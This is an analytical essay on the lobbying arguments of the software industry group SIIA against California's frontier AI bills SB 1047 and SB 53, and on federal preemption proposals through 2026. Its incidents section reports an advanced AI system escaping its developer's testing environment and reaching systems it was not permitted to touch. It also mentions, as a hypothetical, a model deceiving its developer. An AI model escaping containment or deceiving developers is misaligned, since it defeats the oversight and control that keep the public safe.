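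Lekas also warned that Californians would lose useful AI tools, including tools that protect them from malicious AI. SIIA told Newsom that the bill would effectively prohibit the release of adaptable models. The bill prohibited release only if a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and being adaptable was not enough to meet that test. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A cautious company might still have held back a useful model for fear of a lawsuit, but neither Lekas nor SIIA gave an example of a tool the bill would have kept off the market.

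SIIA made the related claim that the bill would restrict red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). That claim is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which exempted use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation" from its ban on using risky models.

### Federal oversight and the threat of departure

Lekas thought the federal AI Safety Institute should coordinate oversight, because frontier safety needs "massive resources that no state, even California, can muster". The case for relying on federal expertise was strong, and the bill already did so in part. It required California's guidance to be consistent with the institute's, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it. This reduced the risk of contradictory rules, although other states could still have passed different laws.

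The federal alternative in 2024 was weaker than the bill Lekas was asking California to give up. Kohler and Klaus noted that many companies had promised to test their models, but no law required it. Lekas considered the absence of liability an advantage. Expecting little from Congress, Last wanted California to act, and Lessig warned that Donald Trump had promised to remove the Biden administration's existing protections if he won the election. SIIA still objected to a state law after the amendments, but it remained unclear what would bind developers until Congress acted. The association later made its own federal proposals.

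Finally, Lekas said that companies would weigh "near-impossible standards" against the value of doing business elsewhere, and that foreign developers would gain. But Last called the idea of an exodus nonsensical. California had the talent and capital, and the bill would apply to any developer doing business there, so a company that moved its offices to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. Neither writer offered evidence about what companies would do. By August 30, SIIA had added the argument that innovators who stayed would struggle to compete internationally under uncertain liability.

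### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it did not consider whether an AI system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system (Newsom, 2024). His objections were close to SIIA's preference for regulating applications rather than the technology. Like Lekas, he was concerned about innovation and cited the work of the AI Safety Institute.

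But Newsom also rejected an important part of Lekas's case. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and disagreed with those who said the state had no role in addressing the technology's national security risks. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and said California could not wait for a catastrophe. He did not claim that developers would have to foresee every misuse. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", which is compatible with the argument about missing standards, but he did not say that regulation must wait for those standards.

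Newsom's other main objection was that small, specialised models might prove as dangerous as expensive ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The California Chamber of Commerce had made this argument, but Lekas had not made it in his op-ed. It favours covering more developers, which SIIA would have been unlikely to welcome.

There is no evidence that SIIA caused the veto. The veto message does not name the association, and SIIA was one of many opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Several Democrats in Congress had objected too, and House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote again after the August amendments that substantial problems remained.

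In a statement from his office, Wiener replied that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom then convened a working group on frontier models. In 2025 Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

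## SB 53 and the case for a single federal AI law, 2025–2026

In 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, SIIA called for federal law to replace state AI laws. In its white paper *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI*, which lists Lekas as the contact, SIIA wrote that federal law "must preempt state law on AI oversight", because differing state privacy laws had already raised companies' costs and left consumers unsure of their rights.

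In 2023, SIIA had in mind a much lighter federal law than the one Lekas would later welcome. Existing agencies would oversee high-risk uses of AI in fields such as housing, health and employment, with guidance from NIST. Congress would create no new regulator or enforcement powers. For general-purpose systems, SIIA wanted only restrictions on particular harmful uses. It wrote that regulating such systems during development would be "a fool's errand" as they became more widely available, including through open-source distribution.

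A month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, SIIA's president, Chris Mohr, asked the leaders of Congress to give the AI Safety Institute or a similar body a basis in law. One reason he gave, in SIIA's *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), was to "preempt state legislation" that might hold back AI. He probably meant "forestall", since a body that only tests models would not displace any state law. Mohr expected California to legislate if Congress did nothing, and California did so within a year.

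### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model.

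All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the disclosure rules.

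Lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For some categories of incident, they also limited reporting to cases that had caused harm.

### Lekas's view before and after enactment

Before the bill passed, Lekas told the news service Stateline by email that it was "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards" (States Newsroom, *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, 2025). He said it had the same problems that had led to the veto of SB 1047.

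The article appeared on September 10, days after the last major amendments, so he may have been thinking of an earlier version. The amended bill was not very prescriptive, since it told developers which subjects to cover but let them decide how to manage the risks. The lack of measurable standards had been a serious problem for SB 1047's audits, but it mattered less here because a company can describe its own methods before anyone agrees on the best ones.

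His doubt that the bill would improve safety was better founded. Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law at the Institute for Law & AI, observed in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers every required topic but reveals little. His example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework described its precautions only briefly and in general terms. Bullock saw no realistic way for California to make xAI match its competitors.

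Supporters thought disclosure was still worth having. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur quoted by the Office of Senator Wiener, said the bill would make sure the public had information about the technology's risks. Anthropic, which would have to comply, also supported it.

In an October 17, 2025, essay, after Newsom signed the bill, Lekas called SB 53 "a vast improvement" on SB 1047. He still opposed it, but his argument was now mostly about whether states should regulate frontier models at all.

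### The case against state laws on frontier models

Lekas argued that SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" would give the public a false sense of security. The definition covers only a risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

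The definition leaves a lot out. A criminal who directed a model throughout a devastating cyberattack might fall outside it because a human was in charge. A long series of AI-assisted frauds would also fall outside it if none was large enough to count alone. The obvious remedy is a wider definition, but that would add to the burden Lekas had complained about in September. Opponents of the bill had pushed for much of the narrowing.

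He also thought such laws would divert state resources. SB 53 does create work for the state. The Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the attorney general must each produce an annual report, and a separate consortium must plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. But the companies do most of the work on safety frameworks and risk assessments.

He also objected that states would impose conflicting duties. New York's legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with California's 50. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. New York's final law is closer to California's. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical, though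 Illinois also requires audits.

A developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest, so their differences are more of an expense than a conflict. At a panel on December 1, 2026, Matt Schruers, CCIA's chief executive, gave an example of a real conflict, but from online safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

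Lekas was most persuasive when he argued that states cannot judge risks to national security. Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, largely agrees. He thinks the federal government has far more expertise and that only it can realistically handle complex national security work. Illinois's audit law shows why states may struggle. AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, who will therefore compete to be lenient, and the law doesn't explicitly let the state write rules to prevent this. Lekas's argument is weaker against SB 53, under which California mainly collects information, and gets stronger as states move from requiring disclosure to judging whether a company's precautions are good enough.

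### What Congress would enact instead

Lekas wanted Congress to set baseline duties for frontier developers, in place of state ones. This was a considerable change from 2023, when SIIA dismissed regulation at the development stage. His case against state frontier laws does not extend to all state AI laws. For example, the state laws on deepfakes and election advertising that he cited with approval in 2024 require no knowledge of national security.

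SIIA included the proposal in a policy roadmap in December 2025. Congress had already rejected one form of preemption that July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

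An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting national standard still depended on Congress. Kim and O'Brien (2026) reported in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* that the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to set such a standard and override state AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

The moratorium would have removed state rules and put almost nothing in their place. Lekas's proposal is closer to how preemption has usually happened. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement, and differences between state laws are seldom enough to justify preemption. Federal laws that preempt state rules tend to pass when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule.

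Critics of preemption also doubted that existing general laws could replace state AI laws. According to Just Security, nearly 100 measures in 38 states reflected a judgment that those general laws were inadequate for AI. The software industry itself disagreed about how much state law to displace. BSA (2026), another software trade group, advised Congress to "preempt with precision" and to legislate where consensus already existed.

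### Legal authority for CAISI

In February 2026 Lekas supported the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and create places to test AI systems. SIIA had endorsed an earlier version in 2024. According to the Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), he said Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times the staff and funding of its American counterpart.

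This part of his programme had wide support. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, endorsed the same bill. A few months later, Carson's group was coordinating opposition to preemption. The bill relied on voluntary standards, so companies and their critics could both support it without agreeing on what the law should require of developers.

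### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which addressed both questions. Lekas welcomed the draft that month.

The draft would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, with some wording taken almost directly from SB 53. But it went well beyond SB 53. CAISI would have received $100 million a year, moved out of NIST and licensed independent auditors to check developers' work. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws capped total liability at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

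In return, for three years states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. They could still have enforced laws of general application and some rules that apply after a model's release.

The draft met some of Lekas's earlier objections by letting the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks and having a federal agency judge the risks. But it also focused on catastrophic risk, and if that focus creates a false sense of security in a California law, it should do the same in a federal one. The draft would also have made CAISI a regulator, although SIIA had valued NIST in 2023 partly because NIST was not one. Lekas welcomed the draft anyway, which suggests that he cared more about having a single set of federal rules than about keeping those rules light.

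### The argument against the draft

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Their commission on AI said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Some conservatives also opposed preemption. Chip Roy, a Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

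Later in June, state lawmakers wrote to Congress to warn that the draft could override state laws on privacy, discrimination against workers and homebuyers, and AI trained with copyrighted works or child abuse material, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*. They expected technology companies to use the draft's broad wording in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace. They also complained that it contained no federal framework to replace the state protections. That complaint was wrong about frontier safety, where the federal rules would have been stronger, but fair about most of the other laws they listed.

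Bullock's argument was more damaging because he liked so much of the bill. He called its frontier safety rules the best proposed at the federal level, but concluded that the bill would do more harm than good as written.

His main concern was the phrase "specifically regulating", which no federal preemption law had used before. He thought courts would probably consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Similarly, a state rule for companies that offer chatbots might count as a rule on development if they could comply only by retraining the model.

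On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and a California law on disclosing training data. It would also have overridden Colorado's new AI law, which had just replaced the state's much-criticised AI Act and was already easier on business. It might also have displaced some state laws protecting children from chatbots.

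Bullock worried even more about laws that states had not yet written. He argued that models would become more dangerous over the next three years and that states had found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws. If the federal rules proved too weak, it might be impossible to strengthen them in time. Much would also depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety. The draft's whistleblower protection was also narrower than California's, covering only people who reported violations of federal law.

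None of Lekas's four objections to state frontier laws addresses this. A state doesn't need national security expertise to ban the development of AI that produces child abuse images, and such a ban has nothing to do with the definition of catastrophic risk. His essay supports replacing SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law with a federal equivalent. Bullock thought such a trade would be "a very reasonable compromise". To justify a broader ban on state AI laws, SIIA would have to rely on its older complaint about the cost of a patchwork of state laws.

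### The AI incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested the claim that catastrophic risk is a poor focus for legislation. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trahan said this led her to support the federal draft. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from accessing a related Anthropic model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. According to Representative Erin Houchin, one of the country's most advanced AI systems broke out of its developer's testing environment in July and reached systems it was not supposed to touch (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

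These events make it hard to argue that lawmakers should concentrate on more ordinary harms, but they support Lekas's narrower complaint about SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurt nobody would qualify only in limited circumstances, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A reporting system should collect near misses because they can reveal a danger before anyone dies, and California's could leave out some of the most useful ones.

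The Fable order also supports his view that the federal government should handle national security risks, though it did not do so in the way SIIA wanted. In its October 2024 letter, SIIA had opposed a bill to put AI models under export licensing and asked Congress to let the AI Safety Institute develop a more careful approach. Congress passed no such framework, and the government used export controls instead. Bullock considered this a strong reason to legislate, since the government had improvised with powers meant for other purposes and had given the company no due process.

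### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It kept the audits and incident reports and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to BillTrack50, the bill would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers, but states would keep their authority to protect consumers and minors.

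This was much closer to the exchange Bullock had recommended and to what Lekas's essay can justify. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the bill qualified approval in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). SIIA's position on it is unclear.

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which state laws would survive if they protected people better than the federal law. This would undo much of what the industry hoped to gain, since developers might still have to follow Illinois's audit rules, for example, on top of the federal ones. It would still keep the part of Lekas's programme that builds federal expertise, and states could respond if Congress fell behind.

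Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He opposed broad preemption but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, a position close to Lekas's. Yet his own bill would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and otherwise rely on conflict preemption. Schruers said the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach".

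The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that autumn, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan had not released the full revised text by November 29. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.
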